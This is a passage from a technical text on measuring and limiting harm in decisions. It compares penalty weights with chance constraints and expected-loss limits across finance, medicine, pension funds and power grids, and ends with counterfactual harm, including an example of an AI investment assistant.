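The 10 in that formula is an amount of money, so in pence it would be 1,000. It is the difference in expected excess loss, 1.8, divided by the difference in harm probability, 0.18. A harm of size s incurs a penalty of b + βs each time it occurs, so b/β is the size at which the fixed part of the penalty equals the part that grows. If b is 10β, a loss of 10 is penalised equally for happening and for its size. A loss of 1 then incurs a penalty of 11β, and a loss of 100 incurs 110β. The larger loss is penalised ten times as heavily, which exactly offsets its being ten times less likely.

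The most useful way to get b and β from somebody may be to ask how large a harm has to be before its size matters more to them than the fact that it happened. Many people could answer that, though few could say what b or β ought to be.

### From a penalty to a limit

A decision-maker who cannot choose a penalty weight for harm may still be able to set a limit on it, and the option that is best under a penalty is also best under a corresponding limit. Suppose the option with the best penalised score has a 4% probability of harm. Any option with a higher mean and a harm probability of 4% or less would have scored better, so this option also has the highest mean of all those within a 4% limit. The same argument works for expected excess loss. Li and colleagues prove a version of this for repeated decisions. For any given β, they set the limit equal to the harm that the best policy under the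 penalty produces, and the limit and the penalty then lead to the same policy.

One can also start from the limit and find the penalty rate that matches it. This rate is a Lagrange multiplier, the penalty per unit of harm at which a decision-maker would choose to stop at the limit without being required to. Wu, Jiang and Luo (2025), in *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates*, do this for medical treatments with yes/no outcomes. They want the rule for assigning treatment that helps the most patients on balance while harming no more than, say, 5% of them. They prove that it has the form of the 1 + β rule, which treats a type of patient when the share who would benefit exceeds 1 + β times the share who would suffer harm. The limit determines β, which is higher when the limit is tighter and zero when the limit is too loose to affect the rule.

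For example, suppose there are three types of patient in equal numbers.

| Type of patient | Would benefit | Would suffer harm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 50% | 5% | 10 |
| Medium-risk | 40% | 10% | 4 |
| High-risk | 30% | 15% | 2 |

On average, treatment does more good than harm for every type of patient, so without a limit the doctors would treat everybody and harm 10% of all patients. A 5% limit allows them to treat the low-risk and medium-risk patients, and any β from 1 up to 3 gives the same answer. Under a 3% limit, treating the low-risk patients uses 1.67 percentage points, which leaves 1.33. Treating all the medium-risk patients would take 3.33, so the best policy is to treat 40% of them, chosen by lot. The matching β is exactly 3, where treating medium-risk patients scores the same as not treating them, so the 40% figure comes from the limit and can't be worked out from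 the penalty alone.

Ono, El Chamie and colleagues (2016), in *Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, give a simpler case. A driver may run at most a 1% chance of failure. A safe path costs 20 and fails 0.5% of the time, and a cheap path costs 10 and fails 1.5% of the time. Without randomising, the driver has to take the safe path. Choosing between them by coin toss lowers the average cost to 15 and raises the chance of failure to exactly 1%. A harm charge of 1,000, or 10 for each percentage point, makes the two paths equally good, with a total of 25 each. A lower charge favours the cheap path, which breaks the limit, and a higher one favours the safe path, which costs more than the coin toss.

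Suppose a third path costs 17 and fails 1% of the time. If choosing between paths at random is not allowed, this is the best path within the limit. But it is not the best choice at any harm charge, because the cheap path beats it at any charge below 1,400 and the safe path beats it at any charge above 600. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a smooth example of the same failure, in which every penalty rate below 1 leads to a solution that breaks the limit and every rate above 1 leads to one that is much stricter than the limit requires.

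Lotteries close the gap because harm probability and expected excess loss are both averages. The harm of a lottery between two policies is the average of their harms, weighted by the odds, and its cost is the same average of their costs. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) uses this to prove that the best achievable cost is a convex function of the limit, which is the condition for limits and penalties to match. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) reaches the same conclusion and adds that the match can fail if the controller is not allowed to randomise. Ono and colleagues show that randomising lowers the cost by the difference between the best cost without a lottery and the best bound that a penalty can give (5 in the example with two paths). They also show that a problem with K limits never requires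 a lottery among more than K + 1 policies.

A lottery may not be acceptable, however. The driver's 1% chance of failure holds only until the coin lands. Half the time, the driver then knowingly takes a path with a 1.5% chance of failure, and a passenger who was promised 1% would have grounds to complain. This objection doesn't apply to a limit on the average over many journeys.

The penalty that matches a limit depends on which options are available. If the safe path's cost falls from 20 to 15, the penalty that matches the 1% limit falls from 1,000 to 500, even though nobody's view of the danger has changed. Keeping the penalty fixed would let the amount of harm vary instead of holding it steady, as a limit does. Because the matching penalty changes with the options, a chance constraint can violate expected utility, as Arzac pointed out, and still match some penalty in each problem.

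### Where a value could come from

Ramirez and colleagues think a penalty rate is a poor way to set a safety requirement in machine learning, where developers often train a system by adding a penalty for unwanted behaviour to its measure of error. They argue that the rate "has no meaning on its own", because it links quantities that may have different units, and that a rate that works for one task may fail on another. In one of their experiments, a classifier had to give one of its two answers an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty rates spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 lowest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six highest raised it to 75% or more. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a rate that worked. A method that started from the limit and adjusted the rate during training hit the target with 15 of 20 settings.

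They also reasonably argue that limits make decision-makers more accountable. Raising a limit from 1% to 2% visibly relaxes a requirement. Lowering a penalty rate has the same effect but can pass for technical tuning. They concede that a penalty fits better when harm should be discouraged but there is no natural threshold, because a limit would then draw a sharper line than the problem warrants.

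The complaint about units applies much less to β than to b. Since β compares pounds lost with pounds gained, it can carry over from one problem to another. Psychologists and economists have measured something very similar, the coefficient of "loss aversion", which is the weight people give a loss divided by the weight they give an equal gain. With straight lines on either side of the benchmark, this coefficient is 1 + β. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.82 and 2.10. That would put β at about 0.96.

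This figure is an average of how people have chosen in studies, and it doesn't fit everyone. The loss-tolerant half of the Americans whom Chapman and colleagues surveyed would need a negative β. The average also doesn't establish how anyone ought to choose for somebody else. There is no comparable figure for b, and no single figure could suit all purposes. The value of about €3 that fits the choices of Zeisberger's students is irrelevant to a hospital or a bank.

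Wu and colleagues suggest the more practical approach of trying several penalty rates, working out the limit each implies, and choosing among the limits. A committee with no view on whether β should be 2 or 4 may have a firm view on whether to allow harm to 3% or 5% of patients. This also seems the best way to choose b, as long as the committee repeats the process when the available treatments change.

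### One patient or ten thousand

This leaves open whose outcome X is. Suppose a health service gives 10,000 patients option B, and each independently has a 2% chance of losing 100 and otherwise gains 10. About 200 patients will be harmed, almost certainly between 150 and 250. If the service applies its penalty to each patient and adds up the results, b = 10 reduces the total by 2,000 and β = 1 reduces it by 20,000.

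If the service applies the same penalty to the total outcome instead, the penalty subtracts practically nothing. The total has a mean of 78,000 and falls below zero only if more than 909 patients suffer harm, which is about 50 standard deviations from the expected number, so the total's harm probability and expected excess loss are both practically zero. Even if a loss were certain, a harm charge of 10 on the total would subtract at most 10. A health service that is risk-averse about its total results will therefore act almost exactly as if it were risk-neutral about its patients.

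The total does matter when the harms occur together. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a contaminated batch harms all 10,000 patients and a 98% chance that it harms nobody. Each patient's risk is the same as before, so the sum of individual penalties is too. But there is now a 2% chance that the total loss is a million, and the expected excess loss on the total is 20,000. Penalties on individual losses therefore don't reflect the danger of harming everyone at once, though they do count the 200 scattered victims that a penalty on the total leaves out.

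Thoma argues that health policy neglects individuals' attitudes to risk. Agencies such as Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence compare treatments by their cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year in perfect health or a longer time in worse health. The weights for worse health come from asking people how they value it. But when a treatment's results are uncertain, analysts average the QALYs, whatever the patients think about risk. Thoma calls this "pure risk paternalism".

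In Thoma's main example, one treatment gives every patient 2 QALYs, and another, at the same cost, gives each patient a 50% chance of 5 QALYs and a 50% chance of none. The standard method recommends the second because its mean is 2.5 QALYs, yet every patient might prefer the first. If the benchmark is 2 QALYs, the gamble has a harm probability of 0.5 and an expected excess loss of 1 QALY, so a harm charge above 1 QALY or a loss weight above 0.5 would favour the sure treatment. If the benchmark is zero, neither treatment can do harm, so both penalties are zero and a penalty rule would recommend the gamble, as the standard method does.

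The usual defence is that individual risks average out across many patients. For 10,000 patients, the sure treatment yields 20,000 QALYs and the gamble about 25,000, with virtually no chance of yielding fewer than 20,000. Thoma accepts the arithmetic but replies that a policy can be nearly riskless for society and still very risky for everyone in it, and that caring only about the total treats people as "mere vessels for health". This seems right but incomplete, because the gamble's extra 5,000 QALYs also go to individuals, and anyone who prefers the sure treatment must be willing to give them up.

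Thoma also considers the argument that risk aversion is a mistake which experts should correct. The best reason for thinking so is that someone who keeps refusing favourable bets will almost certainly end up worse off in the long run. That is a good reason to accept small bets about money, but few people face a life-changing treatment often enough for good and bad outcomes to average out. A third defence is that health economists should measure health and leave risk to politicians. Thoma answers that the politicians would need information about individual risks, which only the economists can supply. Even if policymakers may adopt any reasonable attitude to risk and need not follow their patients', that freedom gives them no reason to choose neutrality.

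The choice can change which treatment is recommended. Thoma cites a 1997 study by Cher, Miyamoto and Lenert of treatment for an enlarged prostate in an otherwise healthy 70-year-old man. Surgery gave more QALYs on average than watchful waiting, but mild to moderate risk aversion reversed the ranking because it gave more weight to the immediate dangers of the operation.

Thoma does not propose a single correct degree of risk aversion. Analysts could measure the population's average attitude and use that, or they could test a range of attitudes and leave the decision to doctor and patient where the answer depends on them. A simpler step would be to publish the risk to each patient next to the average. Thoma notes that the British institute already requires estimates of how likely a treatment is to be the most cost-effective overall, but does not require analysts to report the possible outcomes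 for an individual patient.

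## What happens when each measure is used as a limit

A decision-maker seeking the best option within a limit on harm will usually accept as much harm as the limit permits. A chance constraint limits how often harm occurs but not how severe it is, so the decision-maker can save money by letting rare harms get worse. An expected-loss limit reduces this incentive because larger losses count more towards the limit.

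*Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) works out how each limit affects an investor who trades until a set date and wants the highest expected utility from wealth on that date. Both limits use a floor, such as 90% of initial wealth. The first is a chance constraint, which caps the probability of ending below the floor and is equivalent to a ceiling on Value at Risk. The second caps the present value of the excess loss, which is roughly what it would cost today to insure against every shortfall.

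### A market with three outcomes

In the model, investors can buy wealth for each possible state of the economy separately. Suppose there are only three states.

| State | Probability | Price per unit of probability | Cost of 1 payable only in this state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Poor | 8% | 1.5 | 0.12 |
| Worst | 2% | 2.5 | 0.05 |

Money payable in the worst state is expensive for its probability because that is when everybody is short of it.

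The investor has initial wealth of 1, a floor of 0.9 and log utility, so an extra unit of wealth adds 1/W to utility when wealth is W. Without a limit, the best plan makes W inversely proportional to the price per unit of probability, so the investor spends on each state in proportion to its probability. That puts 0.90 on the good state, 0.08 on the poor one and 0.02 on the worst, which buys wealth of 0.90/0.81 = 1.11, 0.08/0.12 = 0.67 and 0.02/0.05 = 0.40. Wealth is below the floor in the poor and worst states, so the harm probability is 10%.

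With a 2% chance constraint, the investor has to reach the floor in the poor state, which costs 0.12 × 0.9 = 0.108. The other 0.892 is split between the good and worst states in the ratio 90 to 2, and buys 1.08 in the good state and 0.39 in the worst. The probability of harm falls from 10% to 2%, but the investor is slightly poorer in the worst state than with no limit, because some of the money that would have gone there now pays for cover in the poor state.

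A 2% limit permits a loss only in the worst state, because the poor state is too likely. If the poor state were split into four states with a 2% chance each, the limit could permit a loss in any one of them instead, but the investor would still choose to take the loss in the worst state. Compared with the plan without a limit, reaching the floor in the poor state costs an extra 0.028 and removes 8 percentage points of harm probability, or 0.0035 per point. Reaching it in the worst state costs an extra 0.025 and removes only 2 points, or 0.0125 per point. An investor who has to reduce the chance of a loss will first prevent the losses that cost least per point.

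### Why the worst states go uninsured

Basak and Shapiro's Proposition 1 gives the general rule. Write q for a state's price per unit of probability and F for the floor. With log utility, the best final wealth under a chance constraint is

W = 1/(yq) if q < 1/(yF)

W = F if 1/(yF) ≤ q < q*

W = 1/(yq) if q ≥ q*

The number y is chosen so that the plan costs exactly the investor's initial wealth, and is about 1.03 in the example. The threshold q* is chosen so that the probability of a state with a price above q* equals the permitted probability. In cheap states the investor is above the floor without extra cover. In intermediate states the investor buys just enough cover to reach the floor. In the most expensive states, those with prices above q*, the investor buys no extra cover. The same pattern holds for any utility function that rises ever more slowly with wealth, with a different formula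 in place of 1/(yq).

The threshold q* depends only on the permitted probability and the distribution of prices, not on the investor's wealth or attitude to risk. Everyone who faces the same chance constraint in the same market will therefore leave the same states uninsured, so their losses will occur together.

The proof turns the constraint into a reward for reaching the floor, which works like a harm charge. In the example, covering the poor state is worthwhile if the charge exceeds about 0.06 units of utility, and covering the worst state if it exceeds about 0.48. Any charge between these values produces the plan above. The charge is the same for every shortfall, but a shortfall costs more to avoid when it is larger or when cover is more expensive.

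Under this plan, the investor in effect buys full insurance against ending below the floor, then sells part of it back through contracts that pay out only in the worst states. Buyers pay a high price for these contracts, and the constraint does not depend on how much the investor will owe them.

In Proposition 2, Basak and Shapiro prove that the average loss from outcomes at or below a second, lower level of wealth is at least as large with the chance constraint as without it. This level is the highest wealth that the constrained investor can have in an uninsured state. The result holds whether or not they weight losses by the price of cover. The proof assumes that the investor's relative risk aversion is constant, as it is with log utility, and that interest rates and the reward for bearing risk do not change.

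In the three-state market, the chance constraint still lowers expected excess loss measured from the floor, from 0.029 to 0.010, because it removes the whole shortfall in the poor state. The shortfall in the worst state grows only from 0.50 to 0.51. Basak and Shapiro report similarly small differences in their more realistic calculations, where an investor with a chance constraint loses 101% to 110% as much in the worst states as an investor with no limit. The constraint's failure to reduce the worst losses is a greater weakness than the slight increase it causes.

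### Capping the loss instead

The alternative is to cap the present value of excess loss. This is the average of the excess losses after each is multiplied by the price per unit of probability of the state in which it occurs. A shortfall in an expensive state therefore counts for more than an equally large and equally likely shortfall in a cheap state, whereas ordinary expected excess loss treats the two alike. Basak and Shapiro find that capping ordinary expected excess loss leads to similar behaviour.

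Under the 2% chance constraint, the present value of excess loss is 0.05 × (0.90 − 0.388) = 0.0256. Suppose a cap of half that amount, 0.0128, replaces the chance constraint. The best plan then gives 1.06 in the good state, 0.90 in the poor state and 0.64 in the worst. Compared with the chance constraint, the investor gives up less than 0.02 of wealth in the good state and gains more than 0.25 in the worst.

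Proposition 4 gives the rule behind this plan. The good and intermediate states look much as before, but in the worst states final wealth is

W = 1/((z₁ − z₂)q)

Here z₁ takes the place of y, and z₂ measures how tightly the cap binds. Subtracting z₂ acts like a discount on cover in the worst states. In the example z₁ is about 1.05 and z₂ about 0.43, so the investor acts as though this cover cost 41% less than it does. Each extra unit of wealth in those states reduces how much of the allowance is used, even if the investor stays below the floor. Under a chance constraint, extra wealth that still falls short of the floor does not help meet the limit.

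Proposition 4 also shows that an investor with a loss cap is never poorer in the worst states than one with no limit.

The comparison so far is unfair to the chance constraint because the cap of 0.0128 is stricter. With a cap of 0.0256, the investor could copy the chance-constrained plan exactly, but would choose a different one.

| Limit | Good state | Poor state | Worst state | Harm probability | Present value of excess loss |
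|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 10% | 0.053 |
| 2% chance constraint | 1.08 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 2% | 0.0256 |
| Loss cap of 0.0256 | 1.08 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 10% | 0.0256 |
| Loss cap of 0.0128 | 1.06 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 2% | 0.0128 |
| No loss permitted | 1.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0% | 0 |

The two plans with a present value of 0.0256 give the same wealth in the good state. Compared with the chance constraint, the loss cap leads the investor to accept a shortfall of 0.05 in the poor state in return for 0.12 more in the worst state. This makes harm five times as likely but the worst harm about a quarter smaller. Ordinary expected excess loss is slightly higher under the loss cap, at 0.012 against 0.010, because the cap gives extra weight to the expensive state. This is the same choice as the one between options A and B, except that here the investor creates the options. In general,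 a loss cap leads to more frequent but smaller losses than a chance constraint.

### How large the difference is

Basak and Shapiro also compare losses under the two limits in a market with a continuous range of outcomes, a 5% interest rate and a floor at 90% of initial wealth. They divide the losses of an investor with a chance constraint by those of an investor with a loss cap, in the states that the first investor leaves uninsured. The ratio runs from 101% to 1,605%. For log utility, a horizon of three months, a 5% chance constraint and a loss cap of 1% of initial wealth, it is 192%. The ratio tends to be higher when the investor is less risk-averse, the horizon is longer or the cap is tighter. They conclude that ratios from 200% to 1,000% are realistic in many cases.

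The extremes reflect the choice of caps more than the difference between the two kinds of limit. The 101% comes from cases in which the cap was too loose to affect the investor. The 1,605% comes from a cap of 0.5% of initial wealth, a 5% chance constraint, a horizon of one year and an investor with little risk aversion. Raising the cap to 1% lowers the ratio to 803%, and raising it to 2% lowers it to 401%. Since the ratio halves whenever the cap doubles, the investor with the cap must be losing the full permitted amount in these states. The other investor's losses are then worth about 8% of initial wealth, or 16 times the cap, but few people would regard a 0.5% cap and a 5% chance constraint as equally strict.

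A fairer test matches the cap to the losses the chance constraint allows. Basak and Shapiro give the figures for log utility and a three-month horizon.

| Chance constraint | Present value of losses under it | Nearest loss cap | Loss ratio in the uninsured states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% of wealth | 0.5% | 196% |
| 2.5% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 157% |
| 5% | 1.7% | 2.0% | 131% |

When the limits are about equally strict, losses in the worst states are still between a third larger and twice as large under the chance constraint. This difference is substantial, though much smaller than a factor of 16, and it is largest for the strictest chance constraint.

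### Gambling on the way down

Because of the jump in utility described earlier, the best plan for an investor with a chance constraint ends either at the floor or well below it, never just under it. So if the market falls before the final date and it becomes unclear which side of the threshold the year will end on, this investor buys more shares than an investor with no limit would hold. A recovery will then lift wealth to the floor, but a further fall will make the loss larger. An investor with a loss cap never holds a larger share of wealth in stocks than one with no limit.

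In Basak and Shapiro's model of a whole market, investors with chance constraints make share prices more volatile when the market is down and less volatile when it is up. Basak and Shapiro suggest that this may help explain the heavy losses of some banks and hedge funds in August 1998, but they do not test the idea on those firms' trades.

In *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices* (2002), Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg revise the original model and reach a more favourable conclusion. They remove the sudden jump in prices when every investor's constraint expires at once, which they consider unrealistic. When half the investors in the revised model have a chance constraint, share prices usually fluctuate less and severe losses are usually less likely than in a market without constraints.

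In some settings, however, a chance constraint makes extreme losses more likely than in the unconstrained market. With a permitted probability of 5%, this happens for returns worse than −25%. With a 1% limit and a floor at 99% of initial wealth, it happens for returns worse than about −30%. The danger also grows when investors consume a large share of their wealth, because they then find it harder to get back to the floor. On this evidence, a regulator who wants a calm market in ordinary years might reasonably accept a chance constraint, but one who mainly fears a crash would need to check the settings closely.

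### What the result depends on

Basak and Shapiro assume that markets are complete, so investors can buy or sell cover against any state at a known price, and that investors know every state's probability. Real investors cannot control their losses so precisely. Someone who can only choose between a few funds may have no way to move losses into the worst 2% of cases. The investor in the model also has to meet the limit only once, on the final date, although Basak and Shapiro report that the best plan has the same structure when the limit applies repeatedly.

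The problem also depends on prices. It arises because protection against the worst outcomes is unusually expensive. If cover cost the same per unit of probability in every state, an investor with log utility would choose the same wealth in all of them and would have no worst state to neglect. Protection against the worst outcomes may well be unusually expensive for flood defences or spare hospital capacity, where the last few cases can cost more to prevent than all the others. Anyone who has to meet a chance constraint at the lowest cost then has the same reason to leave those cases unprotected.

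The loss cap's good performance also depends on the investor's own caution. Under log utility, each further loss reduces utility by more than the one before, so the investor wants to spread losses out. The penalty rules in the earlier sections start from the mean and lack this increasing sensitivity to loss. *Dynamic Asset Allocation and Downside-Risk Aversion* (Berkelaar and Kouwenberg, 2000) studies an investor who uses such a rule, maximising mean wealth minus a multiple of a partial moment. For every order from 0 (harm probability) to 1 (expected excess loss), the best plan leaves the investor with nothing in the worst states.

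The three-state market shows why. Suppose the investor maximises mean wealth minus expected excess loss, so the loss weight β is 1 and wealth below the floor counts double. One unit of money spent on the good state adds 1/0.9 = 1.11 to mean wealth. A unit spent on the worst state adds 1/2.5 = 0.40, which counts as 0.80, so the investor spends nothing there and buys wealth in the good state instead. A unit spent on the poor state adds 0.67, which counts as 1.33, so the investor raises wealth there to the floor. Final wealth is 1.10 in the good state, 0.90 in the poor state and 0 in the worst state.

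A harm charge b between 0.6 and 1.6 produces the same plan. The investor covers the worst state only if β is above 1.78 or b is above 1.6. An expected-loss limit would at least cap the average loss, but this investor would still put all the permitted loss into the worst state.

Penalising losses in proportion to their size is not enough to protect against ruin. The decision-maker must already dislike large losses more than proportionately, or the rule must penalise them that way. Berkelaar and Kouwenberg find that orders above 1, which penalise large losses this way, produce more prudent behaviour. The investor then accepts small shortfalls from the benchmark in the intermediate states, but wealth still falls to zero in the most expensive states.

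### Which limits a computer can handle

The two limits also differ in how hard it is to find the best option that satisfies them. The difficulty depends on whether the set of permitted decisions is convex, meaning that any blend of two permitted decisions is also permitted. If the set and the function being minimised are both convex, an optimiser can make small improvements until none remains, and it will have found the best decision overall. Otherwise, it may stop at a decision that is only better than similar ones.

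Suppose an emergency service has 10 fire engines to divide between two towns. There is a 10% chance of a fire in the first town that needs all 10, a 10% chance of such a fire in the second, and an 80% chance of no fire. A chance constraint requires the probability of a shortage to be at most 10%. Sending all 10 engines to either town satisfies it. Sending five to each does not, because a fire in either town would then cause a shortage, making the probability 20%. The set of permitted allocations is therefore not convex.

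Expected excess loss behaves better. It is 0.1 × 10 = 1 engine if all 10 go to one town, and 0.1 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 1 engine if the towns get five each. An expected-loss limit of 1 permits all three plans. (Tossing a coin to decide which town gets all 10 would keep the probability of a shortage at 10%, but a random choice between two plans is different from a blend of them.)

*On convex problems in chance-constrained stochastic model predictive control* (Cinquemani, Agarwal and colleagues, 2009) proves the general result for automatic controllers. If the outcome is linear in the decision, then in each scenario a blend of two decisions has an excess loss no larger than the same blend of their excess losses. Averaging over scenarios preserves this, so the set of permitted decisions is convex. The argument fails for the probability of harm because each scenario then counts as 0 (no harm) or 1 (harm).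 A blend of a decision that scores 0 and one that scores 1 may score 1, which is more than the same blend of their scores.

Engineers call an expected-loss limit an "integrated chance constraint". The name comes from the fact that expected excess loss is the area under a curve of harm probabilities, as in the discussion of stochastic dominance:

E[max(Z, 0)] = ∫ P(Z > s) ds, for s from 0 to infinity

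Z is the amount by which the outcome breaks the limit, and the curve P(Z > s) gives the probability that this amount exceeds s. A chance constraint restricts the height of the curve at s = 0, and an integrated chance constraint restricts the area under it from s = 0 onwards.

Cinquemani and colleagues show that a chance constraint is convex when the random disturbances follow a distribution such as the normal, exponential or uniform, the outcome is linear, and the controller's reactions to disturbances are fixed in advance. If the controller also has to choose how to react, the constraint may not be convex. The usual remedy is to replace it with a stricter convex constraint, which is safe but may rule out better decisions.

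### A pension fund with 5,760 futures

Toukourou and Dufresne (2015), in *On Integrated Chance Constraints in ALM for Pension Funds*, show how limiting the chance of harm differs from limiting its size in a large practical problem. A pension fund must choose its investments and contribution rate each year for five years. The aim is to keep expected contributions low while holding enough assets to pay future pensions. The computer model uses 5,760 scenarios for future wages and investment returns.

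A chance constraint needs a yes/no variable for each scenario to record whether the fund falls short in it. If the fund could fall short in at most 2% of the 5,760 scenarios, the optimiser would have to choose which 115 scenarios to allow shortfalls in, and the number of possible selections is extremely large. Basak and Shapiro's investor makes this choice by sorting states by price, but the pension fund has no comparable ranking of its scenarios.

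Toukourou and Dufresne credit Haneveld with the solution, which is to let the yes/no variables take any value from zero upwards. Each variable then measures the size of the shortfall in its scenario, not just whether one occurred. A limit on their average is an expected-loss limit, and the problem becomes linear. It had 616,321 variables and nearly a million constraints, and the computer took 381 seconds on average to solve it. Toukourou and Dufresne's tests compare two versions of the expected-loss limit, so they do not show how much longer a chance constraint would have taken.

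The results change gradually as the limit loosens. The example fund starts with assets worth about 92% of its liabilities, and the limit applies to the expected shortfall below 105% of liabilities one year later. With a limit of 2.5% of current liabilities, the fund must charge the maximum contribution rate of 30% of wages. The rate falls steadily to 27% as the limit rises to 4%, and loosening the limit further has no effect. Toukourou and Dufresne, citing earlier work by Drijver, add that the set of permitted decisions changes smoothly with an expected-loss limit but abruptly with a chance constraint.

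Toukourou and Dufresne concede one advantage to the chance constraint. A permitted probability of 2% means the same for a small fund as for a large one, and pension managers are used to working with such probabilities. An expected-loss limit is an amount of money, so a limit that is generous for one fund may be impossible for another to meet. They therefore set the limit as a percentage of liabilities. Of the two penalties, the harm charge is the one that depends on the unit of money, so anyone who switches from a penalty to a limit has to check the units again.

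### Small and large overloads on a power grid

Convexity does not help when the outcome is not linear in the decision. The equations for alternating current make finding the cheapest safe way to run a power grid a non-convex problem, even when demand is certain. Roald and Andersson (2017), in *Chance-Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow*, nevertheless solve it with chance constraints on generator output, voltage and current. They treat the effects of small deviations from the forecast as linear and assume that the deviations follow a bell curve. Each chance constraint then becomes a safety margin. If the permitted probability of exceeding a line's current limit is 1%, the forecast current must be at least 2.33 standard deviations below that limit.

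The method is fast, taking 32 seconds on a desktop computer for a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes and 941 uncertain loads. It was also fairly accurate on a test grid with 24 nodes, where the highest violation probability for any constraint was 1.3% when the permitted level was 1%, and 9.2% when it was 10%. Chance constraints can therefore be usable in practice if the uncertainty is well-behaved and approximate answers are acceptable.

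Roald and Andersson then checked whether limiting the probability of violations also controlled their size. They solved the problem for permitted probabilities from 1% to 15%, in steps of one percentage point, and simulated 2,000 random cases each time. For each type of constraint they recorded the largest expected violation, which is an expected excess loss. It generally rose with the permitted probability, but at some steps a looser chance constraint led to smaller expected violations. They conclude that a lower permitted probability usually helps, but that controlling the size of violations directly is more effective.

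A single line with a fixed amount of uncertainty would not behave like this. If the current follows a bell curve with standard deviation s and only just satisfies the chance constraint, the expected excess loss rises steadily from 0.0034s at a permitted probability of 1% to 0.078s at 15%. But s is not fixed, because when the constraint changes, the optimiser changes which generators run and how hard, and this alters the uncertainty on each line. Sampling noise may also contribute, since 2,000 cases contain only about 20 violations of a constraint that fails 1% of the time. Roald and Andersson do not separate the two explanations, so the exact dips in their results deserve little weight. The general point still holds, because a chance constraint alone gives the optimiser no incentive to limit the size of the remaining violations by keeping s small.

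Roald and Andersson give a more worrying example involving equipment failures. A planner could limit the overall probability of system failure and weight each breakdown, such as the loss of a power line, by its probability. The optimiser might then allow a very high probability of overloads after a very rare breakdown, with possibly catastrophic results. Roald and Andersson say that planners need to consider the impact of a violation as well as its probability. If planners lack the tools for that, a rule of thumb may be safer, such as allowing violations after a breakdown to be at most twice as likely as in normal operation.

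## Harm compared with what another action would have done

The benchmark has so far been a fixed number, such as zero or 90% of initial wealth. Doctors and courts usually need one that differs from person to person. Counterfactual harm compares a person's outcome with what would have happened to the same person under another action. If a patient dies after taking a drug, the drug did harm only if the patient would have lived without it. The drug also did harm if the patient lives five more years but would have lived ten without it.

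Let Y₁ be a person's outcome under the action in question and Y₀ the same person's outcome under the alternative. Both measures keep their form, with Y₀ in place of t:

harm probability = P(Y₁ < Y₀)

expected excess loss = E[max(Y₀ − Y₁, 0)]

In a population, the chance of harm is the share of people whom the action leaves worse off than the other action would have. The size of harm is the average loss across the whole population, counting zero for anyone who isn't made worse off. If a drug shortens the lives of 2% of patients by five years each, the chance of harm is 2% and the size of harm is 0.1 years.

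### Losses that the agent causes

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, describe two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom die of the disease. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Survival is 80% with either treatment, so a rule based only on survival would rank them equally. But Treatment 1 kills nobody, while half of the patients killed by Treatment 2 would have recovered without it, so Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour Treatment 1.

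Richens and colleagues measure harm by its expected amount. As with gains and losses from a fixed benchmark, the change in the average outcome is the expected benefit minus the expected harm. Someone who maximises the average will therefore accept any amount of harm if it brings slightly more benefit. To counter this, Richens and colleagues subtract expected harm again, multiplied by a "harm aversion" that is the loss weight β with a new benchmark. An action then beats the default when its expected benefit exceeds (1 + β) times its expected harm.

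To show that this differs from ordinary caution, they imagine an investor, Alice, who has put $80 into the stock market. Her return follows a bell curve with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any number up to 20, make a clever trade that adds $10 to the return for certain, or cancel the investment and give her back the $80. The benchmark for harm is the return she would have had if the assistant had left the investment alone.

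| Action | Mean return | Chance of making Alice worse off | Expected excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 20 | $2,000 | 16% | $158 |
| Make the trade | $110 | 0 | 0 |
| Cancel | $80 | 58% | $51 |

An assistant that subtracts a multiple of the variance chooses smaller multipliers as its aversion grows, and eventually cancels. It never makes the trade, even though that would leave Alice $10 better off whatever the market does. An assistant that subtracts counterfactual harm never cancels, because cancelling would cost Alice money whenever the market did well. It either multiplies the investment by 20 or makes the trade, depending on β.

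The contrast is real, but the example makes harm aversion look a little better than it is. The variance-averse assistant avoids the trade only because cancelling pays as much as $80. If it paid $70, some levels of variance aversion would favour the trade. The harm-averse assistant multiplies Alice's investment by 20 for any β below about 12, so even a harm aversion of 10 would expose her to enormous losses. A harm charge would restrain the assistant even less. Any multiplier above 1 makes Alice worse off in the same 16% of cases, so the charge is the same for a multiplier of 1.01 as for 20, and it would have to exceed about $11,900 before the assistant chose the trade.

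The difference between the two assistants comes from the benchmark. An assistant that used a loss weight with a fixed benchmark of zero would also never make the trade. It would multiply by 20 for β up to about 11.5 and cancel above that.

Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful if another action has at least as good an average outcome and causes less expected harm. They also prove that, for any objective that scores only the circumstances, the action and the actual outcome, the world could change in a way that makes the objective favour a strictly harmful action, even if the agent then learns the new probabilities perfectly. The proof requires a default, at least two other actions, and a user who cares about more than which action the agent takes. It shows that such a change exists, not that it is likely. An objective that subtracts expected harm never favours a strictly harmful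 action, almost by definition, but an agent using it has to know what would have happened under the default.

### A default outcome and weighted probabilities

Beckers and colleagues agree that Treatment 1 does less harm than Treatment 2, but calculate that the treatments harm 16% and 20% of patients, instead of 0% and 10%. They compare each treatment with all the available alternatives and take being cured as the default. Treatment 1 leaves 20% of patients to die. If the effects of the two treatments are independent, Treatment 2 would have saved 80% of those patients, or 16% of all patients. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients before the disease can, so it causes all of those deaths.

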